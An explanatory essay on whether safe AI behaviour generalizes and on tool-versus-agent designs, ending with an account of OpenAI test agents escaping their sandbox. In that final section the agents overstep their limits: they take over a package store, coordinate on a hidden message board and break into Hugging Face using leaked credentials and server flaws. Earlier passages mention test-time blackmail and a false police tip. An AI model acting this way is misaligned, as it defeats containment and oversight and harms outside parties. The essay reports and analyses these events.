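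$$k_{\text{safe}}(q) = \frac{b}{r(1-a)}\,q.$$

This holds up to $q = 0.84$. Beyond that, $k_{\text{safe}}$ stays at 0.6, which is enough to cancel a whole deviation within an hour.

| Importance of a deviation, $q$ | $k_{\text{unsafe}}$ | $k_{\text{safe}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 0.143 |
| 0.4 | 0.059 | 0.286 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.571 |

When $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the indifferent rule changes by 0.028 and the safe rule by 0.143, about five times as much. The Lipschitz constant of a mapping is the largest such change in the output per unit of change in the input:

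$$\text{Lip}(k) = \sup_{q_1 \neq q_2} \frac{|k(q_1) - k(q_2)|}{|q_1 - q_2|}.$$

In the greenhouse example, the right controller changes by at most 0.165 per unit of change in the task under the indifferent mapping, and by up to 0.714 under the safe one. If a new task is 0.1 away from a familiar one, its right controller can therefore differ by up to 0.017 under the indifferent mapping and 0.071 under the safe one. So when safety matters, knowing the right controller for one task is a less reliable guide to a new task.

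### What the theorem guarantees

Slutzky and colleagues prove a version for systems with many dimensions, in which matrices $A$, $B$, $D$, $R$ and $Q$ replace the single numbers:

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \;\geq\; \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\bigl(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\bigr)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

The double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector. $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and it is close to 1 if deviations last longest in the direction in which control is strongest and effort is penalised least. The proof compares an upper bound on the indifferent mapping's constant with a lower bound on the safe mapping's.

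There are three conditions. First, deviations must die out quickly enough on their own:

$$\|A\| < 1 - \frac{1}{1 + \bigl(\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{2}\,\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\bigr)^{-1}}.$$

For the greenhouse's values of $b$ and $r$, this means $a$ must be below 0.36. Second, $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric and must commute with one another and with $R$, so that the system splits into separate one-dimensional problems like the greenhouse. Third, at least one of the directions that determine $\alpha$ must have some carry-over from one step to the next and some exposure to disturbances.

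The guarantee is often weak. In the greenhouse example, the formula gives a factor of 1.11, while the true ratio of the constants is 4.3. If $a$ is 0.35, the factor falls to 0.95, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe mapping has the higher constant, even though the safe mapping's constant is still higher. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also estimated both constants for 90 random systems without requiring the three conditions, and report that the safe mapping's constant was consistently higher.

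The paper also stresses that the factor can be arbitrarily large, but this is less alarming than it seems. In one dimension, the ratio of the two constants is $1 + 1/|a|$, which grows without limit as $a$ approaches zero. At $a = 0.01$ the ratio is 101, even though the safe constant has fallen to 0.505, from 0.714 in the original greenhouse. The ratio is large because the indifferent controller hardly responds to the task.

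A higher Lipschitz constant also doesn't always make a mapping harder to learn. Below $q = 0.84$ the greenhouse's safe rule is a straight line, so a student who knows that can work it out from two examples. Multiplying any mapping by ten also multiplies its constant by ten without making the mapping more complicated. Slutzky and colleagues say they use the constant as a proxy for difficulty and rely on earlier research for the connection. Their experiments are stronger evidence that safe behaviour is harder to extend to new tasks.

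### The linear system

The first experiment used random ten-dimensional linear systems that did not meet the theorem's conditions. In one version, a neural network received 64,000 tasks with the correct controller for each, then had to produce controllers for 16,000 new tasks. The score is the squared error divided by the squared size of the correct answer, multiplied by 10,000, so a score of 100 means a typical error of about 10%.

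On new tasks, the network scored 14 with the indifferent teacher and 1,266 with the safe one, or typical errors of about 4% and 36%. The larger size of the safe controllers can't alone explain the gap, because the score measures error relative to the size of the correct answer. A failure to learn the training tasks can't explain it either, because the network fitted the safe controllers more closely than the indifferent ones in training (1.2 against 13).

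In another version, the network was given demonstrations from 800 tasks instead of complete controllers. On new situations within those tasks, it did almost equally well with either teacher, but on new tasks it did more than 100 times worse with the safe teacher on this squared measure.

One plausible reason is that a safe controller has to guard against the worst disturbance. When a system has many dimensions, a small change in the task can change which direction is most vulnerable, and the best controller may then change abruptly. The greenhouse has only one direction, so this can't happen there.

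The safe teacher can be harder to copy than the indifferent one, even on practised tasks. When Slutzky and colleagues gave the network complete controllers for twenty-dimensional systems, its error on its training tasks was 188 with the safe teacher and 46 with the indifferent one.

### The simulated quadcopter

In the second experiment, a small neural network flew a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, to a target position. Each flight lasted two seconds, during which the network set the rotor speeds 100 times. The network was trained on 30 targets and then tested on 10 new ones.

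The researchers trained two safe teachers. The risk-avoidance teacher learned to reach its targets without entering any of the 25 forbidden cubes in the simulated space. The risk-handling teacher learned to fly while a second network pushed the drone in the most damaging direction, with a force of up to 20% of its weight. The indifferent teacher ignored the cubes and had never trained against the pushes.

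| Experiment | Teacher | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, from demonstrations | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Indifferent | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoiding cubes | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Safe, handling pushes | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Indifferent | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer software | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| | Indifferent | 15.8% | 16.9% |

On new targets, the typical error in rotor commands was about 12% for the student that had to avoid cubes, 14% for the one that had to handle pushes and 5% for the one with the indifferent teacher. These figures don't measure how often a drone entered a cube.

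The student also lacked the positions of the cubes. Its input was only the drone's state and the target position, so it had to infer where the cubes were from how the teacher flew. If the route to a new target passes a cube that no demonstration came near, the student has no information about that cube. Some of the error may therefore come from missing information, as with the agent that met "access blocked" and could not determine why.

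### The customer-software agent

The third experiment is the closest to the work of a commercial agent. It adapted an existing benchmark for web agents and used SuiteCRM, a program companies use to keep customer and sales records. The tasks came from 30 templates for creating or updating records, such as adding an account with a given name and phone number. The student practised on 24 templates and was then tested on the other six.

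Most of the benchmark's safety rules were arbitrary, such as a requirement to fill in the job title before the first name, so the researchers replaced them all with seven of their own. The agent must tell the user before it saves personal data or a deal worth more than $5,000, and it must warn the user if a new customer record would contain no phone number or email address. The other five rules require a warning just before the agent enters a suspicious value, such as an obviously fake email address, a phone number that doesn't have ten digits, or a due date earlier than the start date. In the examples the researchers generated, each value that could be invalid had a 40% chance of being invalid.

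The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The safe version had the rules in its instructions, and the indifferent version did not. The student was Meta's LLaMA-3.2 with one billion weights, which is very small for a language model today. It trained on seven runs of each practised template. The safe teacher's student chose a different action from its teacher 25.9% of the time on new templates, compared with 16.5% on practised ones. For the indifferent teacher's student, this rate was only about one percentage point higher on new templates.

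An action counted as correct only if it matched the teacher's character for character. The safe teacher had to write warnings, so a student that gave the right warning in different words was marked wrong. The safe teacher took 2,673 actions over its 270 runs and the indifferent teacher took 2,349, so the extra actions made up about 12% of the safe total. The gap between the two students on new templates was nine percentage points. If the wording of warnings varies between templates, that could explain much of the gap. A count of how often each student broke a rule would have been more informative.

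The student also never saw the rules and had to work them out from examples, whereas a company would normally write its rules into the agent's instructions. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is for a small model to infer unwritten rules from examples, but doesn't measure how well a large model applies rules it can read.

The new tasks were also close to the old ones, since all 30 templates were for filling in records in the same program. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed way to describe how far an agent has generalized. One paper may claim success because an agent handles new kinds of room, and another because it handles travel sites as well as shops. They propose placing all such claims in a shared hierarchy, such as one that narrows from web tasks to travel to ticket booking. In such a hierarchy, the customer-software student failed to match its teacher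 when the tasks changed only very slightly. This makes the result more worrying, if the errors were about safety and not wording.

### Safety training in other models

Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only imitation and not other approaches, such as learning through direct interaction with an environment. The strongest evidence that safe behaviour carries over to new tasks comes from reinforcement learning. *ToolHazard* (2026) describes a collection of simulated environments in which an agent uses tools while an attacker tries to hijack it. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion weights. An agent earned the full reward only if it finished its task without being hijacked, so it could not earn that reward by doing nothing. After training, the models were safer and more capable in separate environments with substantially different tools, and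 on AgentDojo, a benchmark that other researchers had built. They also resisted kinds of attack that were absent from their training.

This is stronger evidence that safe behaviour transfers than the customer-software experiment is that it doesn't, because the new environments differed more and the test measured whether attacks succeeded. But resisting a hijack may be an unusually easy kind of safety to transfer, since much the same rule applies in every task, which is not to obey an attacker's commands. In the linear system, the safe response was different for each task. An agent that must decide which customers to warn, or which of a company's folders it may open, is somewhere between these two cases.

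Reinforcement learning can also make an agent less safe. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to use a search tool. In one test condition, this training lowered the safety of the models' search queries by up to 68.6%. They found a pattern in the models' internal activity that controlled how safe the queries were, and reduced the reward whenever the activity moved in the harmful direction. This restored the original level of safety without reducing accuracy, even though the training data contained only harmless tasks.

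Imitation has a similar side effect. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training models on ordinary, harmless agent tasks made them better at those tasks but also more likely to carry out harmful requests. However, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents kept 84% of their gains from safety training after further training to be more helpful, although the researchers had expected a dramatic loss. This shows that safe behaviour can survive further training, but not whether it extends to unfamiliar tasks.

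Developers also need safety to carry over from conversation to action, because much of a model's training is still conversation. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a study in which standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent. The paper attributes this to the training method, which usually compares two written answers to one short prompt and includes none of the tools and repeated steps of an agent's work.

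Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* provides evidence on both sides from a much larger model. Anthropic tests its models in invented situations that tempt them to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone. Training on situations very similar to the test greatly reduced the blackmail but did not improve results on a separate, broader assessment. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after this kind of training, but according to the company it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

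Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, did improve behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the training material. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* gives some of the company's figures. Training on examples of good behaviour reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding the ethical reasoning behind those examples reduced it to 3%. A set of conversations in which Claude advised people facing dilemmas worked as well as a set 28 times larger that imitated the test. The advice result is more impressive because Claude learned from advising others and then behaved better when it acted itself.

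These findings come from a company testing its own product, and they concern blackmail, which is a flagrant kind of misconduct. A model that has learned not to blackmail anyone might still submit a form it should have left alone. The findings still weaken the claim that safe behaviour is inherently hard to transfer to new tasks. A model that has learned the reason for a rule can draw on that reason when a new task calls for a different action, whereas a model that has only seen demonstrations must infer which features of the old tasks mattered.

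### General models or the way they learn

Slutzky and colleagues compared two teachers, not a general model with a specialist. Their theorem and experiments are about any learner that has to work out safe behaviour for new tasks from old ones. A specialist has the same problem whenever its job includes tasks it hasn't practised. The customer-software student was close to a specialist, since its training covered one kind of record-keeping in one program, and it still did worse on new templates.

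The results support limiting which tasks an agent is given. On tasks they had practised, the students usually copied the safe teacher about as well as the indifferent one. A company that gives an agent 30 tasks, and trains and tests it on all 30, largely avoids the problem of transfer, whether the model is general or narrow. A company that lets customers ask for anything can't train and test its agent on every task.

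The results are also evidence against assuming that an agent trained on demonstrations of some tasks will be safe on the rest. Slutzky and colleagues doubt that more training on a subset of tasks will be enough. They suggest looking for ways to represent tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them. A written rule may partly do this. "Warn the user if the phone number doesn't have ten digits" applies to every form with a phone number, including forms the agent has never seen, but a model has to understand the rule and recognize when it applies.

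General models are good at this. The safe teacher in the customer-software experiment was a general model that learned the rules by reading them in its instructions. The experiment isn't a fair test of how reliably it followed them, because the researchers kept only templates on which both teachers had completed every run. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-5 agents still broke a security or safety requirement in a fifth of customer-service runs. But if safety on new tasks depends on understanding why a rule exists, replacing a general model with a narrower one could make the problem worse, unless the company also restricts the agent to tested tasks.

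## The proposal to build many bounded services instead of one agent

The proposal to confine AI systems to limited jobs is older than the language models it would now restrict. It began as an argument about whether machines far more capable than any that existed at the time would need to act at all.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Researchers at a charity called the Singularity Institute expected someone to build an AI that would reshape the world in pursuit of a goal, and they wanted to work out in advance how to give it a goal that people could live with. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that they had overlooked a safer kind of machine. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user, who can ignore the suggested route.

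Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to one instruction. Both first calculate

$$A^* = \arg\max_A \; P(A, D),$$

which is the action $A$ with the highest score $P$, given the data $D$. An agent then carries out $A^*$. A tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought that programmers could almost always separate the calculation from the execution, so they could simply leave the execution out. He also saw no reason for such a program to deceive anyone, because nothing in it aims at getting the user to accept the answer.

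Some people told him that a tool would have to act anyway, to collect data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed, perhaps with a few safe actions such as search queries, and request anything else it needed, with reasons. As people gained experience, they could stop reviewing particular kinds of request. Others objected that someone would build an agent regardless, to get ahead of rivals. He answered that such a person would ignore the institute's safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

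Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He argued that "just make suggestions" doesn't specify a design. A planner can't score every possible action, so its answer depends on which plans its search happens to find. Someone then has to understand that answer. The true explanation for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify even that the protein will fold as the machine predicts.

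If designers reward plans that people understand or like, the program selects its words for their effect on people, which is what Karnofsky hoped to avoid. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without first getting permission. For example, a car applies stability control without displaying a suggestion first.

In the comments, Karnofsky offered a more precise version based on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry the policy out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI has no readable account of the outside world to print, because it predicts its own sensory input by combining a huge range of programs, and nobody knows what the symbols inside those programs stand for.

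Language models have since weakened part of this reply, because they explain their proposals in ordinary English. But a readable explanation may still be impossible to check. A traveller can check the date and price of a proposed flight in seconds, but a manager can't check 3,000 lines of code that quickly. If she runs the code unread, the tool has in effect acted through her. Tool AI therefore protects people only to the extent that they can and do judge its answers.

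Karnofsky's separation lets a programmer leave out the execution step, but another programmer can add it. Scaffolding does roughly this to a chat model.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He had once guessed that experts were unworried for good reasons, and that the tool-agent distinction might be one of them. He had since concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, but he did not claim that tool AI was unworkable.

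### General ability as a collection of services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that nobody needs a single very capable machine like the adviser Karnofsky pictured. It proposes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do one kind of task. Each service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The collection can become as general as people want even if no system in it is general.

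His main example is translation. A translation system takes in text and puts out text, and its job ends with the last sentence. To translate superbly, it would need broad knowledge, such as chemistry for a textbook, psychology for a novel and sport for a match report. Developers would train it on as much of the world's writing as they could get. Yet this knowledge doesn't extend its task beyond the text it is given. If the developers also train it to be fast and cheap, the training penalizes any computation it spends on something else.

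Drexler's proposal allows specialized services to have extensive knowledge. His translator might know more than any person alive, but he thinks it would be safe because of the tasks it takes on.

This is Drexler's answer to a well-known worry that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Whatever its final goal, an agent may do better by staying switched on, improving itself and acquiring resources. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals with no limit in scope or time. He recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. A request for the best move that this computer can find in three minutes would not justify this, because the extra machinery would arrive after the deadline.

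When a customer wants something that no existing service covers, other services build a new one. They interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, build and test the system, and monitor it in use. Each of these steps is also a task with an end. The finished product does not change while in use, so its developer can test it thoroughly before release. Learning happens in the laboratory, using data from many copies at once.

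Under this proposal, three services might book the flight to Lisbon. One turns the request into a date, a route and a price limit. Another searches for flights and returns a list, from which the traveller chooses. A third makes a single payment of the stated price to the chosen airline. The search service may read a page with hostile instructions, but it can't spend money. The payment service, which can, receives only an airline, a flight and a price.

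Some errands don't divide neatly into bounded services. The airline may ask an unexpected question halfway through payment, and a request to keep someone's inbox under control has no natural end. Drexler calls it an open question how many tasks resemble translation. He also expects people to want systems that plan and act in the world, and his model allows agents as one kind of product.

An AI can also do harm while staying within a bounded task. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police, it had a small job with an obvious end and no need to acquire power. Drexler's proposal removes one motive for large-scale harm, but it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, and the damage from those depends mostly on what the AI has access to.

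Drexler would also use some services to check others. The usual objection is that highly capable AIs might collude against the people they work for. He thinks designers can make collusion difficult by using many systems with different histories and objectives, giving each a single decision that the others mostly can't observe, and setting things up so that one defector is enough to make collusion fail. Much of this is good engineering anyway, because varied critics find more errors. But a planner and a critic that are copies of the same model don't provide that variety.

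### The price of one large model

Drexler later added an economic argument in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025). The computing cost $C$ of training a model grows with its number of parameters $N$ (its weights) multiplied by the number of tokens $T$ (fragments of text) in its training data. Developers get the most for their money by increasing both together, so

$$C \propto N T \quad\text{and}\quad T \propto N, \quad\text{which gives}\quad C \propto N^2.$$

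A model one-tenth the size therefore costs one-hundredth as much to train. In billions of parameters,

$$1 \times 500^2 \;=\; 100 \times 50^2 \;=\; 10{,}000 \times 5^2.$$

For the price of one 500-billion-parameter model, a developer could train 100 models with 50 billion parameters each or 10,000 with 5 billion each. Each small model would also be 10 to 100 times cheaper to run, and together they would have 10 to 100 times as many parameters. The last column of this table assumes 20 tokens of training text per parameter and is not part of Drexler's argument.

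| Same training cost | Parameters in total | Cost of running one model | Training text in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model of 500 billion | 500 billion | 1 | 10 trillion tokens |
| 100 models of 50 billion | 5 trillion | 1/10 | 100 trillion tokens |
| 10,000 models of 5 billion | 50 trillion | 1/100 | 1,000 trillion tokens |

Together, the specialist models need far more text than the single model does. If each one learns only its own field, someone has to find a trillion tokens about cardiology, another trillion about contract law, and so on. If they all train on much the same general text, they spend most of their training learning the same things.

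That repetition also uses up capacity. Suppose competent work in any field requires a common core of language, arithmetic and general knowledge that takes up 40 billion parameters. Each 50-billion-parameter specialist then has 10 billion left for its speciality. Together, the 100 specialists hold $40 + 100 \times 10 = 1{,}040$ billion parameters' worth of different knowledge, which is about twice as much as the large model rather than ten times as much. The 5-billion-parameter models couldn't hold the core at all. These numbers are invented, but the advantage shrinks whenever specialists need to know the same things.

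The calculation also leaves out what a model gains from combining fields. Someone who asks whether a chemical spill affects the sale of a house needs an answer that draws on chemistry, law and house prices. Drexler himself had made a similar point in 2019. He expected a module for translating chemistry textbooks to benefit from modules trained on mathematics, and one for the history of chemistry to benefit from both chemistry and history. He concluded that the best division of knowledge would be soft, and that designers would choose it for efficiency, not to restrict what any part could do.

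His safety argument is therefore separate from his cost argument, and someone can accept it without accepting that many small models would cost less. It requires bounded tasks, and one large model could do many of those, each under its own restrictions.

*Orchestrating Intelligence* acknowledges that specialist services require more than computing. Someone must decide where a specialist would be useful, prepare its data and judge its output, and the people who can do this are in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, not in AI companies. Someone must also coordinate the specialists. Drexler concedes that companies found it cheaper to spend capital on one general model, and that training on everything at once "has proved unexpectedly powerful". He adds that in 2019 he had "no idea" how strong and general language models could become.

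He thinks these barriers are now coming down, because AI assistants can help a cardiologist build a cardiology model and general models can coordinate the specialist models. Some small models, such as ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters, are already very good at one thing. Developers can also fine-tune an existing general model by giving it extra training in one field, which avoids much of the cost, though the result may keep the original model's blind spots.

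### Why people turn tools into agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks tool AIs won't remain tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that agents have an economic advantage and become more intelligent by acting.

The economic argument is that people slow the work down. Suppose a machine spends nine minutes on a job and a person spends one minute approving the result. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 minutes, and the person accounts for more than half of it. No improvement in the machine can bring the job below one minute. In general, if the person's share of the original time is $h$, the job can never become more than $1/h$ times faster. The owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the machine improves.

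Branwen adds that people may stop being useful for checking an AI's work. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also want results more than advice. People who ask for directions, for example, would rather get to their destination without driving.

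The market has moved the way he predicted. But agents such as Meta's Muse do still ask for approval of big steps, which a simple version of the argument wouldn't predict. A review is worth paying for when

$$p\,c\,L > r,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the agent is wrong, $c$ the share of errors that the reviewer catches, $L$ the loss from an error and $r$ the cost of the review. Say that an agent gets 1% of bookings wrong, a wrong booking costs €300, and a traveller who checks catches 80% of errors at a cost of €0.50 in time. The check saves €2.40 on average, so it is worth doing. For a step that only reads a page, $L$ is close to zero and a check is a waste of time.

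The check can easily stop being worth its cost. If the traveller has approved 200 correct bookings in a row and now catches only 10% of errors, the check saves €0.30, which is less than it costs. If the agent improves until it gets only 0.1% of bookings wrong, the check saves just €0.24, even with an attentive traveller. Branwen's pressure to remove checks therefore acts gradually, on one kind of action after another. A company also counts only the losses that it or its customers bear. The time a police department spends on a false tip isn't in the company's $L$, so the company will remove more checks than outsiders would want.

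The second argument is that choosing makes a system more intelligent. Suppose you want to find a material's melting point, to the nearest degree, and you know it is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Testing random temperatures takes about 1,000 tests, but you need only ten if you use each result to halve the remaining range. Branwen finds the same advantage at every level of machine learning. Systems do better when they choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to try. AlphaGo learned to play at a professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself.

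He also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and merely give answers. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also ignores safety, although the point of a tool is that it can't act even when it wrongly concludes that it should.

The problem with the second argument is that Branwen uses "action" for very different things. Concentrating on one part of a sentence is an action in his sense but changes nothing outside the computer, and choosing which page to read next changes very little, whereas paying a bill changes someone's bank balance. Nearly all his evidence concerns choices about computation and data, which a system could make without access to accounts or forms. AlphaGo became superhuman without touching anything beyond the board. Drexler similarly separates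 learning from use. A developer can let a system learn by trial and error in the laboratory, then release a fixed product that only answers questions.

Even so, systems that choose their own data may be hard to keep harmless. When Yang and colleagues trained models to use a search tool, the models' queries became less safe. Branwen once thought the idea that a tool might start behaving like an agent was mostly theoretical. He changed his mind when he saw how well GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent.

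### General agents with specialised tools

Recent systems combine the two designs. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes Biomni, a 2025 system from Stanford in which a general language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages (some of them AI models) and 59 databases. NovelSeek, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is a group of agents that develops training methods and model designs for particular scientific tasks, an early form of Drexler's service for building new services. Consumer agents in 2026, such as OpenAI's dots, follow a similar pattern.

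Drexler was right that a general system would rely on specialised parts, since a database does some tasks better than a language model. But Branwen was right that a general model would direct those parts. In Biomni, a general model chooses the tools and decides what to do with the results. Hyland and colleagues warned about this arrangement, in which the system as a whole may not be bounded even though its parts are.

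Drexler acknowledges that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous resources with very little ability of its own, and that harmless parts can combine in harmful ways. He proposes limiting what the coordinator knows by filtering its training data, and letting it consult selected specialists for the rest. People could then monitor the requests that pass between them, which would make some dangerous plans easier to notice. Monitoring wouldn't help much if a plan depended on submitting a form that looks like any other, because the request to submit it would look ordinary too.

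The systems don't show which design is safer. Companies chose general coordinators because these were available and useful, and no one has built a comparable set of bounded services to measure them against.

### Aguirre's proposal to bar a combination

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He would encourage systems without the full combination, which he classes as tool AI. These include a highly capable protein-folding program, which is narrow, and a broad assistant that needs constant supervision.

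To enforce this, he proposes to require developers to report the computing power they use and to set hard caps on it for both training and operation. The caps could be built into chips, which is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. Developers of systems with the full combination would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove carelessness. More limited systems would be exempt. Safety requirements would also rise with risk.

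Strict liability would make the company pay for losses to outsiders, such as the police department's wasted time, so it would have reason to keep more of the checks that companies now drop under market pressure. But Aguirre reserves this liability for the most dangerous systems. A mediocre agent with a customer's saved passwords might escape it, because his three properties include intelligence but not access.

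A ban on combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy is also hard to apply to a model, because autonomy depends largely on the program around it. A developer could release a very intelligent and general assistant that waits for a person at every turn, and a customer could make it autonomous the same day by running it in a loop. A regulator would have to either monitor every deployment or treat the assistant as an agent from the start, and the second option would prohibit much of what the ban was meant to permit.

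Aguirre's caps partly answer this, since they limit computing power whatever people do with the model. But Drexler's arithmetic implies that developers could get around a cap on training. Suppose the cap allows any training run that uses up to 1% of the computing power needed to train a 500-billion-parameter model. A developer could then train a hundred 50-billion-parameter models and have a general model coordinate them. Drexler, who was not writing about Aguirre, expects restrictions on computing to become less effective for this reason, and thinks that risky capabilities could come from less visible developers. Aguirre's cap on operation would still apply to the hundred models once they ran together. But running each one takes a tenth of the computing power that the large model would need, so the group could do much more before it reached the limit.

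Another objection is that companies and countries in a race won't stop. Aguirre replies that the winner would not gain the power it expects, because a superhuman system would absorb that power itself. If governments came to believe this, it would be in their interest to agree to a mutual limit, as with nuclear weapons. Whether they will believe it in time is a political question, and Aguirre himself says the will to act is missing.

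### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, proposes building AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues outline a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and a second part answers questions by working out what those theories imply. Both parts express uncertainty as probabilities, so if two theories fit the data equally well, the answer should reflect both. The paper is a research plan, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue it.

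Bengio's proposal is close to Karnofsky's tool, but gives more detail about how the system would work inside. Karnofsky's tool searches for the action with the highest score, while Bengio's system estimates what is true and has no preference about what its users do with the answer. That removes the incentive to shape an answer for its effect on the reader, which was one of Yudkowsky's main concerns. His other concern remains, because the theories of a very capable system may be as unreadable as AIXI's programs.

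The main practical objection, made by Branwen, is that customers want a flight booked, and a system that only estimates probabilities doesn't book it. Customers could also build an agent around such a system, with a program that queries it for the action most likely to get them what they want and then takes that action.

Bengio and his colleagues reply to the commercial part of this objection by proposing to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability is too high. The guardrail needs no goals and no access to anyone's accounts.

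If the designers set the guardrail to allow any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, a fifty-step booking could carry a total risk of up to about 0.5%. A stricter threshold would reduce this risk, but it requires accurate estimates of very rare events, for which there is little data. It would also block more harmless actions, which would tempt customers to switch the guardrail off.

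## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI offers its customers a rough counterpart to Bengio's proposed guardrail, a second model that reviews an agent's riskier steps and can block them. This reviewer was not running in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Because the agents left a record of their reasoning, the break-in is one of the best-documented cases of general-purpose models doing things no one had authorised.

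### The test and its boundaries

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other method. Some of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. OpenAI states in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

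About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off its classifiers, which are filters that stop its products from helping with dangerous hacking. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's coding product to stay within bounds.

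Each agent worked in its own container, a closed-off workspace without direct internet access. Agents could get software packages from an internal store, which fetched them from the internet. OpenAI was therefore relying on two technical boundaries, one separating the agents from each other and one separating them from the internet. The store was a weak point in both because all the agents used it and it was connected to the internet. The limits of the task existed only in the agents' instructions.

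### The warnings before July

Agents had been misusing the store for two months. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, so the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the store to get onto the internet. A team inside OpenAI saw some of this around that time.

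On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring alert the next day led staff to the test and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' traffic then grew so heavy that the store crashed on 4 July. OpenAI discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers responsible for security incidents still hadn't understood why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

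### What the agents reached

OpenAI restarted the test with tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July some of them reached the internet through the rebuilt store, and that evening one agent started a new message board. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board. By 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

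The agents used access credentials that some Hugging Face users had left in public view. They also found flaws in the servers that process datasets. Within 13 hours of first running their own code on one of these servers, they had administrator-level access in more than one part of Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some other private data. They stored what they took in an account at another company, and broke into a workspace that someone had rented from a cloud provider.

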